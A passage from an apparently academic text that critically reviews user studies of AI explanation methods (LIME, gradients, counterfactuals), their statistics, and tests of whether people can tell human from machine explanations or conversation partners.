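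Experiments on image classifiers have the same difficulty with familiar material. Participants bring prior knowledge to photographs of real objects, so *Two4Two* (2021) presents a set of artificial images designed to avoid this. The images show two imaginary animals built from blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. Peeky has one pair of legs closer to the middle of its body than Stretchy does.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, trained a classifier on a version of these images in which colour also gave a clue to the type of animal. When the legs were in an ambiguous position, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Block shape was also associated with the type of animal, but only when the legs were enough to identify it. Background colour was irrelevant. Participants watched tutorial videos about the animals and the kind of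 explanation they would see, then said whether each of five attributes, including legs, colour and background, was relevant to the classifier.

One group saw counterfactual images, which show how an animal would have to change for the classifier's score to move from one type to the other. A second group saw "concepts", groups of images with highlighted regions that the classifier appeared to treat alike. The baseline group saw 50 images sorted by the classifier's score, without any explanation method. Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people and analysed the answers of 192. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

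| | All five attributes | Legs | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted images only | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 |
| Counterfactual images | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 |

Counterfactual images made the colour clue easier to find, but their overall advantage over the sorted images was not statistically significant. They also misled some people about the background, because the method changed it slightly along with everything else. People who saw concepts did worse than random guessing.

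Sixt and colleagues decided against forward prediction because an earlier study had found it very hard for participants. It would also have worked badly here because their classifier was 96.7 percent accurate. A participant who had learned from the videos to look at the legs could have predicted nearly all of its outputs without noticing that colour mattered. Unfamiliar material doesn't protect against belief bias if the experimenter also teaches people the task. These participants had known about Peeky and Stretchy for only a few minutes, but that was long enough to have a belief about the right answer.

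Participants also had beliefs about how classifiers work. One argued that colour could not be relevant because both animals came in blue. Most people who reasoned in this all-or-nothing way missed the colour clue, while others realised that a classifier might use colour as probabilistic evidence. Hiding the task or inventing new animals does not remove such assumptions.

### Models that disagree with their readers

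González and colleagues took a different approach in their experiments on reading comprehension. They told participants what the task was, but used models and texts that would make participants' own answers misleading. The models were three versions of BERT:

- The strong model had learned to answer questions in the normal way and got about 75 percent of those in the experiment right.
- The medium model was a smaller version, which scored about 20 points lower on F1, here a measure of overlap with the correct answer.
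- The weak model was the one that had learned to look for the question's last word in the passage. It was right about 15 percent of the time.

One question was when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded. The answer in the passage is the ninth century. The weak model's rule gives "recorded", which no sensible reader would answer.

In half the conditions, the passages contained distractor sentences, which resemble the question and can fool a model but rarely fool a person. For the question about "Norman", a distractor might be "The Greek version of the word Saxon was first recorded in the fourth century." A participant who predicts "ninth century" when the model has answered "fourth century" is probably giving her own answer.

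The experiment compared two explanation methods that use gradients, which measure how strongly a model's output reacts to a tiny change in each part of the input. Plain gradients take this measurement once, at the actual input. Integrated gradients take it at many points on a path from a neutral reference input x′ to the actual input x, and combine the results:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

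Here F is the model's output and i indexes one part of the input. The two methods differ when an output has levelled off. Suppose F equals x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the plain gradient is zero, as if x had no influence. With a reference of 0, the integrated gradient is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the output. In theory, one might expect integrated gradients to give better explanations.

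#### Predicting the model's answers

For forward prediction, 123 crowdworkers answered about 35 questions each. González and colleagues treated each worker's first 15 answers as training and left them out of the main results. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the model's, with the figure for all answers in parentheses.

| | No explanation | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
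|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, original passages | 45 (53) | 84 (71) | 79 (82) |
| Strong model, distractors | 38 (35) | 52 (46) | 49 (57) |
| Weak model, original passages | 16 (14) | 58 (34) | 69 (64) |
| Weak model, distractors | 12 (10) | 63 (36) | 72 (63) |

Belief bias was clear with the weak model. Without explanations, people gave the true answer 48 percent of the time on the original passages, three times as often as they gave the model's answer, despite getting feedback after every question. Plain gradient explanations led them to stop answering the question themselves, and they gave the true answer only 6 percent of the time.

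The results for the strong model fit the theory less well. A participant who always answered correctly would have matched the model's answer about 75 percent of the time, but people without explanations matched it only 45 percent of the time. They gave the true answer just 46 percent of the time. Perhaps they read carelessly, or, as González and colleagues suggest, they had seen the model make mistakes and expected more, but couldn't tell when it would make them. People who saw integrated gradients gave the true answer 88 percent of the time. Some of the gain in prediction may therefore have come from highlights that helped people find the correct answer in the passage. If the test had used only a strong model, all of the gain would have looked like understanding of the model.

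In the main results, the better method depends on the model. Integrated gradients lead by 5 points with the strong model on the original passages, and plain gradients lead by 11 points with the weak one. González and colleagues conclude that an experimenter who tested only a good model could recommend the wrong method.

The conclusion is plausible, but the reversal is fragile because it appears only when the first 15 answers are excluded. When all answers count, plain gradients lead in every row. González and colleagues apparently chose the cutoff of 15 after seeing when accuracy began to rise. They suggest that integrated gradients take longer to learn from. If everyone answered exactly 35 questions, the figures imply an extreme version of this, in which people with integrated gradients correctly predicted almost none of the weak model's first 15 answers, fewer than people with no explanation.

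Each figure in the table also comes from only about ten people, because different people took part in each condition. The significance tests used average scores per question, so they don't account for the possibility that one group was more attentive than another. Such a difference could easily explain a 5-point gap between two methods, but it is unlikely to explain the large gains over no explanation.

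#### Choosing the better model

In a second experiment, 48 crowdworkers saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the model they thought would perform better. When comparing the strong and weak models, they chose correctly 95 percent of the time with integrated gradients and 89 percent with plain gradients, a difference that was not significant. When comparing the strong and medium models, they chose correctly 85 percent of the time with plain gradients but only 52 percent with integrated gradients, which is close to chance.

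Here the change in ranking is much larger and doesn't depend on leaving out answers. Participants' comments suggest a reason. When they compared the strong and medium models using integrated gradients, about half of their comments were complaints about irrelevant highlighted words, compared with about 15 percent with plain gradients. People seem to have looked for the model whose highlights made sense to them, which works when one model is absurd but not when both are fairly reasonable.

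But this judgement is still based on belief. González and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients may have been the more faithful method, in which case the words that looked irrelevant did influence the models, and an expert might have used them. Testing people on a harder pair of models can show where their intuitions fail, but not which explanations are true.

For later experiments, González and colleagues recommend clearer instructions, less time pressure and pay that rewards careful work. They also propose questions about fictional worlds, similar to the alien recipes. Fiction would stop participants from answering from general knowledge, but in reading comprehension the correct answer is normally in the passage. Participants could still find it there and give it instead of the model's answer, so the experimenter would also need a weak model or distractor sentences.

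## Scoring the predictions, with the results for LIME

A participant can match a model's outputs by imitating the model or simply by knowing the right answers, so a single score is rarely enough to judge an explanation method. Gonzalez and Søgaard recorded three measures for each task, with and without LIME:

- Model-label accuracy is the share of test items on which participants gave the same answer as the model. This is the main score of the Reverse Turing Test.
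- True-label accuracy is the share on which they gave the true label. Participants were supposed to ignore it, so a high value suggests that they relied on their own knowledge.
- Time is the average length of a test session of 15 items.

The effect of an explanation method is its gain, the model-label accuracy with explanations minus the model-label accuracy without them.

An experimenter can also use the F1 score instead of accuracy, which matters when the model gives one answer much more often than the other. Suppose a classifier flags 10 out of 100 tweets as hateful. A participant who always answers "not hateful" matches 90 of its labels without having learned anything. Her F1 score for the hateful class is zero, because she never predicts a hateful label. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the participant's "hateful" answers that match the model, and recall R is the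 share of the model's "hateful" labels that the participant predicts. Gonzalez and Søgaard report only accuracy, which is reasonable for their known tasks because they chose items so that the model gave each answer about equally often.

### The 2020 results

Each cell of the table shows the figure for plain text, then an arrow, then the figure for LIME. An asterisk marks a difference that Gonzalez and Søgaard found significant at the 5 percent level. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on its full test set.

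| Task | Model-label accuracy | True-label accuracy | Time (min:s) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (known) | 0.557 → 0.694* | 0.767 → 0.794 | 3:00 → 1:50* | 0.822 |
| Hate speech (known) | 0.562 → 0.715* | 0.706 → 0.609 | 2:18 → 1:10* | 0.573 |
| Sentence length (hidden) | 0.470 → 0.310* | 0.612 → 0.360* | 5:32 → 8:15 | 0.846 |
| Subject number (hidden) | 0.500 → 0.430 | 0.397 → 0.491 | 9:43 → 8:50 | 0.901 |
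| Verb tense (hidden) | 0.542 → 0.581 | 0.449 → 0.500 | 7:02 → 4:51 | 0.942 |

LIME raised model-label accuracy by 0.137 on sentiment and 0.153 on hate speech, and roughly halved the time participants needed. It lowered accuracy on sentence length by 0.160. On subject number and tense, the differences were small, opposite in sign and not significant.

The sentence length scores need a different yardstick from the others. Random guessing gives 0.5 on a task with two answers, but only about 0.17 on a task with six equally common bins. A standard correction subtracts the chance level and divides by the room above it:

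corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The corrected score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Without LIME, it is 0.36 for sentence length and 0 for subject number, although raw accuracy is lower for sentence length (0.470) than for subject number (0.500). LIME lowered the score for sentence length to 0.17, but raised it from 0.11 to 0.39 for sentiment and from 0.12 to 0.43 for hate speech.

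Times are harder to interpret. Participants spent about 12 seconds on each sentiment item without LIME and 7 seconds with it. They may have understood the model faster, or they may have read three shaded words and skipped the rest of the review. On tense, sessions were more than two minutes shorter with LIME, a larger saving than on either known task, but this difference was not significant. Each participant produces only one time per session, so there are far fewer times than answers to compare.

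Without LIME, a session took two to three minutes on the known tasks and five to ten on the hidden ones. Gonzalez and Søgaard attribute the speed on known tasks to belief bias, which gives people a quick answer. That is plausible, but the sentences also came from different sources, and people tend to be slow at any puzzle whose rules they don't know.

### Separating imitation from knowledge

Without LIME, participants gave the true label much more often than the model's label on both known tasks, as one would expect from belief bias. Gonzalez and Søgaard point out that participants were also better than the hate speech classifier at giving the true label (0.706 against 0.573), even though they had been asked to imitate it. This comparison is less fair, because the classifier's figure comes from its full test set, while the participants saw a selection with extra mistakes.

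On a task with two answers, these two accuracies are enough to work out how often participants predicted the model's mistakes. Let M be model-label accuracy, T true-label accuracy and a the share of displayed items that the model labelled correctly. As before, c is the fraction of the model's correct labels that participants predict, and e is the fraction of its mistakes that they predict. If the model is wrong and there are only two answers, a participant who doesn't give the model's answer must give the true one. Therefore

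M = a·c + (1 − a)·e

T = a·c + (1 − a)·(1 − e)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes c and gives

e = 0.5 + (M − T) / (2(1 − a))

If the model is right on exactly half of the items, then e = 0.5 + (M − T), and adding the two equations gives c = M + T − 0.5. For hate speech without LIME, e is 0.5 + 0.562 − 0.706, or about 0.36.

| | Model right, no LIME | Model right, LIME | Model wrong, no LIME | Model wrong, LIME |
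|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Hate speech | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

Gonzalez and Søgaard do not report these figures, which are calculated on the assumption that true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives were equally common. They write that the four groups were "balanced across the training and test data", which could instead mean only that the training and test sets had the same mixture. The sentiment results rule out the classifier's ordinary mixture, in which 82 percent of labels are correct, because e would then be negative. For hate speech, the ordinary mixture is close to half correct and half incorrect. Using a = 0.573 raises e from 0.33 to 0.62, which hardly changes the conclusion.

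The balance can't have been exact, since there were 45 test items per task. The 0.99 for sentiment also looks too high, and perhaps somewhat more than half of those reviews had correct labels. If 60 percent did, the figures would be 0.77 and 0.91 for correct labels, and 0.24 and 0.38 for mistakes.

Under either assumption, LIME worked differently on the two known tasks, although the overall gains were nearly the same. On hate speech, about four-fifths of the gain came from tweets that the model had mislabelled. Participants went from predicting about a third of its mistakes to predicting more than half, and still did well on its correct labels. This shows that they had some idea of which tweets the model would get wrong. They weren't just guessing after losing confidence in their own opinions, which would have brought both figures to 0.5, or giving the opposite of the true answer.

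If the sentiment items were evenly split, more than half of the gain came from reviews that the model had labelled correctly. When the true label and the model label differed, participants with LIME still gave the true label more often. The shaded words may have helped them judge the review, as highlights appeared to help people find the right answer in González and colleagues' reading experiment. Such a gain counts in full towards model-label accuracy but is weak evidence that anyone understood the classifier.

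Each figure is based on about 60 answers. If the answers are independent, the rise from 0.36 to 0.61 on hate speech is larger than chance would usually produce, but the rise from 0.29 to 0.40 on sentiment is not. Gonzalez and Søgaard could settle this without the assumption about balance by splitting their recorded answers according to whether the model was right.

### Why LIME made sentence length harder

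Gonzalez and Søgaard expected LIME to fail on sentence length, because shading three words cannot show how many words a sentence has. LIME's developers write on the page *LIME* that it explains a classifier in terms of words, "even if that is not the representation actually used by the classifier".

If a classifier's output depended only on the number of words, LIME would give every word the same weight, given enough altered copies. With 500 copies, the weights differ slightly by chance, and the three words with the largest weights are shaded. The real classifier used an average of BERT's vectors for the words in the sentence, so some words may have carried more information about length than others.

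LIME's inability to express the rule explains why it didn't help, but not why it made participants less accurate. They could have ignored the shading and counted words. Without LIME, many evidently discovered that the labels depended on length and counted words, because true-label accuracy was 0.612 on a task where guessing gives about 0.17. With LIME, it fell to 0.360, so fewer participants found the rule or they applied it less well.

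Gonzalez and Søgaard attribute this to anchoring, in which participants see the shaded words immediately and then look for a rule about words. The explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't test it. The shading could also do harm by implying that certain words matter, regardless of when it appears. An experimenter could show the plain sentence for ten seconds before adding the shading. If anchoring is the cause, the delay should reduce the harm.

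The sentence length results also conflict with Gonzalez and Søgaard's general claim that participants are not biased by their own knowledge on hidden tasks. Without LIME, participants chose the true length bin 61 percent of the time and the model's bin 47 percent of the time. Once they had worked out that the labels referred to length, they seem to have judged it themselves instead of imitating a classifier that was sometimes wrong.

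### Does LIME work only with the help of prior beliefs?

The contrast between known and hidden tasks leads Gonzalez and Søgaard to speculate that LIME's explanations are partial and help only when people can supplement them with approximately correct beliefs. If so, LIME would be useful only for tasks people have experience with, and only when the model performs reasonably well.

The condition about model quality fits the results badly. The hate speech classifier was the worst of the five, yet LIME's gain was largest there. The subject number and tense classifiers were both more than 90 percent accurate, but LIME made no clear difference for either.

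The claim about experience is more plausible. A participant who sees "hilarious" shaded in a review can guess that it counted towards "positive" if she knows the task, but if the task is hidden, she may not know what a shaded "were" counted towards. However, the highlights were grey, and with LIME's usual colours she could have seen that "were" counted towards one label and "is" towards the other, even without knowing the task. The results may therefore show that people need prior beliefs to interpret grey highlights, and coloured highlights might have worked better.

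#### Comparing the gains directly

A significant gain on one pair of tasks and no significant gain on another do not by themselves show that the gains differ. That requires a direct comparison of the gains, which Gonzalez and Søgaard do not report. It is best to leave sentence length out of this comparison, because LIME cannot express that task's rule. The average gain is 0.145 on the two known tasks and −0.016 on subject number and tense, a difference of 0.16.

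If the 1,200 test answers were spread evenly over five tasks and two conditions, each combination of task and condition had 120, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the gains runs from about 0.04 to 0.28. Assuming the answers were independent, LIME probably did help more on the known tasks.

What caused the difference is another matter, because the known and hidden tasks also differed in their texts and classifiers.

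#### A floor effect on the grammatical tasks

Participants showed a floor effect on subject number and tense, staying near chance in both conditions, with model-label accuracy between 0.430 and 0.581. Scores on the known tasks without LIME were hardly better, at 0.557 and 0.562, but for a different reason. Participants predicted most of the model's correct labels and few of its mistakes, which averaged out to slightly more than half. The choice of items therefore hid how much they knew about the texts. On the grammatical tasks, they didn't know what to look for. Their true-label accuracy was between 0.397 and 0.500, whereas someone who had recognised the task could have identified most of the tenses correctly.

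The choice of items may have made this failure inevitable, because participants could hardly have learned either rule if half of the labels broke it. Gonzalez and Søgaard don't say whether they balanced correct and incorrect labels on the hidden tasks, but the results suggest they did. A participant's two accuracies can differ only because of items the model got wrong, since the model label and the true label match on all the others. The gap between the accuracies therefore can't exceed the share of wrong items. On tense without LIME the gap was 0.093, so the model must have got at least 9.3 percent of the displayed items wrong, compared with 5.8 percent of its full test set. The share was probably much higher, because participants were near chance and are unlikely to have matched the model on every mistake.

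If half the labels were wrong, model-label accuracy could not have shown that LIME had helped participants find the task. Participants who learned from LIME's highlights that the task was about tense, and then identified every tense correctly, would still have matched the model on exactly half of the items, which is chance level. True-label accuracy would have shown the improvement, but it also stayed at chance.

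Sentence length was learnable even with many wrong labels because it has six bins. A classifier that mislabels an eleven-word sentence will probably put it in a neighbouring bin, so its wrong labels still roughly follow the length. On a task with two answers, a wrong label is always the opposite of the correct one.

These two hidden tasks therefore provide little evidence that LIME depends on prior beliefs. The results are equally consistent with LIME being useful on unfamiliar tasks that people have a fair chance of working out.

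### How much 1,200 answers can show

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examines how often experiments in language processing are too small for their purpose. It defines statistical power as the probability that a test will detect a real effect. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent. If 65 percent of all people prefer one dialogue system to another, an experiment with 100 people would detect this preference more than 80 percent of the time, but one with 25 people would detect it only about 30 percent of the time.

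With 120 independent answers per cell and accuracies near one half, the standard error of a gain is

√(0.25/120 + 0.25/120) ≈ 0.065

A gain must be at least about 0.13 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The differences of −0.070 on subject number and +0.039 on tense are well below this. The true gain would have to be about 0.18 to have an 80 percent chance of producing a significant result, and LIME did not achieve a gain that large on any task. Even without the floor, then, the lack of a significant effect on the grammatical tasks is only weak evidence that LIME had no effect there.

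Card and colleagues also warn that significant results from underpowered studies tend to exaggerate the true effect and may even have the wrong sign. If LIME's true gain on sentiment were 0.07, this experiment would detect it about one time in five, and only when the measured gain was at least 0.13. So the gains of 0.137 and 0.153, which are just above the threshold, may well be too high. Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from an experiment's own observed effect, so the figures here use assumed effects.

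#### Repeated answers from the same people

The 120 answers came from about eight sessions of 15 answers each, but all these calculations treat them as if they came from 120 people. One participant may guess the rule and get nearly everything right, while another may be tired and click through the test. The answers are clustered by session, so they contain less information than answers from 120 separate people would.

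A common approximation is that clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ measures how strongly one person's answers resemble each other. With m = 15 and a small ρ of 0.05, the variance is 1.7 times as large, and the threshold for significance rises from about 0.13 to 0.165. None of the three significant effects on accuracy would clearly remain significant.

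This correction is too harsh if the same people worked with and without LIME, because differences in ability then largely cancel out. The Latin square was supposed to ensure that they did. However, the 30 participants gave an average of 40 test answers each, which is fewer than three sessions' worth, and Gonzalez and Søgaard write that the web application randomly assigned people to a task and to either LIME or no explanations. Some of the difference between the two conditions may therefore come from differences between the people in each.

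Steen and Markert measured how badly this can mislead researchers in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021). They had 60 people judge computer-written summaries and estimated how much the judges and documents varied. They then simulated experiments with the same variation but no real difference between the summarising systems. A valid test should report a difference in 5 percent of such experiments. Standard tests that ignored the grouping of answers by judge reported one up to eight times as often, and having few judges made the problem worse. The rate depends on the task and may differ for forward prediction, but the 2020 experiment also had few people giving many answers each.

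The problem was widespread at the time. Steen and Markert surveyed 95 human evaluations from 58 papers, published from 2017 to 2019, that introduced summarising systems. About half of the evaluations had no statistical analysis, and most of the rest used tests that assume independence. Only 26 included a full description of how the work was divided among the judges.

Gonzalez and Søgaard used the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the values from two groups and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Schuff (2024), in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, considers this test unsuitable for yes-or-no answers and recommends Fisher's exact test for separate groups or McNemar's test for paired answers. The choice probably made little difference to the p-values, because on right-or-wrong data the Mann-Whitney test is close to an ordinary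 comparison of two proportions. A larger problem is that the test treats every value as independent. If Gonzalez and Søgaard instead applied it to one score per session, the test was suitable, but they had only about eight scores on each side.

The paper also reports several comparisons without mentioning a correction for multiple testing. As Schuff explains, every additional test adds another chance of a false positive. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, which gives 1 percent for the five comparisons of model-label accuracy. Assuming independent answers, the result for sentiment has a p-value of about 0.03 and would miss that threshold, while those for hate speech and sentence length have p-values of about 0.01 and would be borderline.

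### The missing control

Gonzalez and Søgaard report no results for the control condition with random highlights, and participants may never have completed it. They say they had at least two answers for every test item in every condition. With 45 items, five tasks and three conditions, that would require at least 1,350 test answers, but they report 1,200. They also describe their data as covering two conditions, with and without explanations.

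A comparison with random highlights would have tested whether LIME's choice of words mattered. Any shading can change how people work, perhaps by making them read less or reminding them that they are supposed to imitate a machine. If random highlights had raised accuracy on hate speech as much as LIME did, the gain would have had nothing to do with the classifier. Nguyen's results make this unlikely for film reviews, where LIME's words helped far more than random ones. But Nguyen's participants had no training, and the results may differ for hate speech in tweets.

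The control would have been most useful for sentence length, where it would have shown a developer which problem to fix. If random shading had done as much harm as LIME, that would mean highlights distract people from counting, whereas less harm would mean the particular words LIME highlighted had suggested a false rule.

The recent conference paper *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* shows why such a control is needed. It examines methods that use one language model to describe in words what another represents internally. These methods can do well on benchmarks without access to the described model's internals, so a good score doesn't prove that the descriptions reveal anything about them. Similarly, a gain with LIME proves that LIME revealed something about the classifier only if uninformative highlights don't produce the same gain.

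### A better analysis

Researchers can account for repeated answers with a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of the explanations while allowing people and items to differ. For a test with known and hidden tasks, it could have the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁·L + β₂·H + β₃·L·H + u + v

Here p is the probability that an answer matches the model label. L is 1 if the participant sees LIME and 0 otherwise, and H is 1 if the task is hidden and 0 otherwise. The term u is the participant's general ability, and v is how easy the item is. The effect of LIME is β₁ on known tasks and β₁ + β₃ on hidden ones, so β₃ measures how much hiding the task changes the effect. Adding a term for whether the model was wrong, combined with L, would separate imitation from knowledge. To test several explanation methods, an experimenter would add a term for each.

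*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) used a model of this kind to test explanations of automated planning. It analysed whether participants answered correctly, with separate terms for individual participants and 48 questions.

The item term is easy to forget. Most researchers accept that their participants are a sample and that their conclusions should apply to other people. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that the same is true of the material participants see. Without an item term, the analysis treats the 45 tweets as the only ones of interest, so a significant result doesn't show that LIME would help with other tweets.

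Researchers disagree about how much variation the model should include. In the formula above, LIME has the same effect on everyone, apart from differences between known and hidden tasks. Steen and Markert follow the advice to include every kind of variation the design allows, so in their version LIME could help some people and harm others. Including more variation guards better against false positives but needs more data. The planning study kept the simpler version because more complex ones gave similar results.

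The 2020 dataset is small even for the simple version. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) cites simulations in which a model for yes-or-no outcomes needed at least 50 groups with 50 observations each to give reliable estimates. Gonzalez and Søgaard had 30 people with about 40 test answers each. In a study of this size, it may be safer to give every participant both conditions, calculate one gain per person and test whether the average gain differs from zero. Steen and Markert also suggest reducing the data to independent values in this way.

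Planning the sample size in advance would be better still. Card and colleagues recommend simulation, in which the researcher assumes an effect, generates thousands of artificial experiments with it, runs the intended test on each and counts how often the result is significant. For the Reverse Turing Test, the artificial data should include differences between people and items. Even without these differences, detecting a gain of 0.10 with 80 percent power requires about 390 answers per condition, or 26 sessions of 15 items, and detecting a gain of 0.07 requires about 800. If all 30 participants had completed both conditions of every task, each condition would have had 450 answers per task.

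Steen and Markert found that, for the same budget, researchers compare summarization systems more reliably by collecting one judgement on each of many summaries than several judgements on each of a few. In the 2020 experiment, each test item had fewer than three answers per condition on average. Using 120 different items per task, each answered once with LIME and once without, would have taken no more of the participants' time and supported conclusions about a wider range of texts.

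On hidden tasks, the analysis also needs a criterion for whether a participant has learned the task, because an average can hide a split between people who have and people who haven't. Suppose that participants who realised the labels depended on sentence length chose the true bin 90 percent of the time, and everyone else guessed. The true-label accuracies of 0.612 without LIME and 0.360 with it would then mean that about five out of eight people found the rule without LIME and two out of eight with it. A difference that size among sixteen people could easily be due to chance, even though it looks convincing when the data are treated as 240 separate answers.

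Besides asking participants to state the rule, an experimenter could require a minimum score on the last training items. In a task with two possible answers, someone who guesses has about a 1 percent chance of getting at least nine of the last ten right. This check works only if the labels on those items mostly follow the rule, so the extra mistakes would have to be introduced in the test.

The experimenter should first compare the share of all participants who learned the task in each condition, and separately report the accuracy of those who learned it. Comparing only the successful participants would be wrong. If LIME helps slower participants find the rule, the successful group with LIME will include people who would have failed without it, and its average accuracy may be lower even though LIME helped.

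## Asking people whether an explanation came from a human or a machine

Biessmann and Treu built their source identification test around asking participants where the highlighted words came from, which is not part of the Reverse Turing Test.

Biessmann and Treu worried that explanations could lead people to trust a model when they shouldn't. They cite experiments in which people followed a model's wrong predictions because the explanation looked intuitive or human, and evidence that people trust a human over an algorithm even when they know the human performs worse. A machine explanation that passes for a human one could therefore lead people to trust a prediction they shouldn't. Forward prediction can't detect this, so Biessmann and Treu wanted a separate measure of how human an explanation looks.

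### The 2021 experiment

Biessmann and Treu recruited 145 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker first classified some film reviews as positive or negative and marked the three words that mattered most to the decision. The worker then saw five other reviews from the same set of 50, each with a predicted label and three highlighted words. Either a person or a model had supplied the label and the highlights, and the worker had to say which.

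The model was a logistic regression, which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. It was right on 80 percent of the reviews in the experiment. Biessmann and Treu chose the model's three words by measuring how strongly each word's presence correlated with its output.

Biessmann and Treu left out 12 workers who had classified fewer than 60 percent of the reviews correctly. The other 133 correctly identified whether an explanation came from a human or a machine in 53 percent of 670 judgements. Biessmann and Treu concluded that people could not tell the two kinds of explanation apart, so the machine's explanations passed the test.

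The design may have contained a clue that the workers missed. Biessmann and Treu discarded human explanations that came with a wrong label, but they don't mention doing the same with the model's. If they kept the model's errors, every explanation with a wrong label came from the model. A judge who answered "machine" for every wrong label and "human" for the rest would then have scored about 63 percent without looking at the highlights.

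The highlights also contained some information about their source. Biessmann and Treu trained the same kind of model to do the workers' task, using explanations labeled with their true source. With more than 30 training examples, it was slightly but significantly more accurate than the workers. Their samples of highlighted words suggest what it might have learned. People and the film-review model both highlighted words like "superb" and "horrible", but only people highlighted "hilarious" and "unfunny", and only the film-review model highlighted "story", "thing" and "reason".

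The workers had no such training. Biessmann and Treu reply that a Turing test assumes people already know what human explanations look like. That assumption is doubtful here, since few people have seen anyone explain a film review by marking three words. Even if it were true, the workers would still have no idea what the machine's explanations look like.

### Measuring sensitivity with d′

An accuracy of 53 percent is hard to interpret on its own, because accuracy depends both on how well workers can tell the two sources apart and on any preference they have for one answer. Humans produced 359 of the 670 explanations, so a worker who always answered "human" would have scored 54 percent.

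Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. Let H be the hit rate, the share of human explanations that judges call human, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of machine explanations that they also call human. Sensitivity is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1.

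The formula assumes that each explanation gives the judge an impression of how human it is, and that she answers "human" if the impression is strong enough. Impressions from each source follow a bell curve, and d′ is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. If the judge becomes more willing to answer "human", H and F both rise, but d′ stays the same because the curves don't move. If she can't tell the sources apart, d′ is 0.

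In the 2021 experiment, H was 0.56 and F was 0.50, so d′ was 0.15 − 0 = 0.15. If the judgements were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.34. At the upper end, a judge with no preference for either answer would be right 57 percent of the time. The workers as a group may have had a slight ability to tell human explanations from machine ones, but they were clearly not good at it.

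Under Biessmann and Treu's rule, an explanation passes unless people beat chance, so passing is easier in a small experiment. With 20 judgements, for example, 14 correct answers would not be significantly above chance at the 5 percent level. An experimenter could avoid this problem by deciding beforehand the largest d′ that still counts as indistinguishable, and requiring the whole confidence interval for d′ to fall below that value.

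Scores below chance also count as a pass, even though they show that judges noticed a difference. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians read written diagnostic reasoning about 31 medical cases. For each case, one text came from an AI system called CaBot and one from a doctor who had discussed the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physicians named the source correctly in only 16 of 62 trials, or 26 percent, with a confidence interval of 17 to 38 percent. They evidently noticed something and drew the wrong conclusion, since reversing all their answers would have made them right about three times in four. One of them found "Human speech patterns" in a text by CaBot and "AI speech patterns" in the doctor's.

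### The same texts before different judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) measured how much the result of a Turing test depends on who judges it. Students exchanged messages with an unseen partner for up to five minutes and decided whether it was a person or a program. Most of the programs were OpenAI's language model GPT-4o with instructions on how to behave. GPT-4o and another 50 people from the same population then read transcripts of these conversations and decided whether each partner was a person or a program.

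The students who had held the conversations were right 64 percent of the time, the readers 60 percent and GPT-4o 49 percent. By Biessmann and Treu's rule, the programs would pass with GPT-4o as the judge and fail with either group of people. Rathi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was a significantly worse judge, but the hit and false-alarm rates are evidence against this. The last column of the table is calculated from those rates.

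| Judges | Humans called human | Machines called human | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers judging highlights (2021) | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Students in conversation | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Readers of transcripts | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o reading transcripts | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

GPT-4o distinguished people from programs about as well as the human readers did. Its accuracy was low because it answered "human" for 81 percent of the transcripts, even though programs had taken part in almost two-thirds of the conversations.

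The figures also combine results for very different programs. Readers recognised ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a machine 88 percent of the time. They mistook GPT-4o for a person 84 percent of the time when it had instructions to write informally and make spelling mistakes, which is more often than they judged actual people to be human.

*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* reports that people got better at recognising AI-written text when they received feedback on their answers, while the time they had previously spent with AI made a negligible difference. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), however, expert judges, defined as frequent users of language models, correctly classified 87.6 percent of roughly 9,000 texts. The two findings are hard to reconcile without knowing what the frequent users had been doing with the models, but either way a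 pass applies only to the judges who took part. Biessmann and Treu's workers had no feedback and only five items each, so their failure is weak evidence of what a trained auditor could detect.

### From highlighted words to written explanations

Three highlighted words give even a skilled judge few clues about whether a human or a machine chose them. They have no style, grammar or argument, and the experimenter sets how many there are. Since 2021, researchers have mostly tested written text, which has many more clues.

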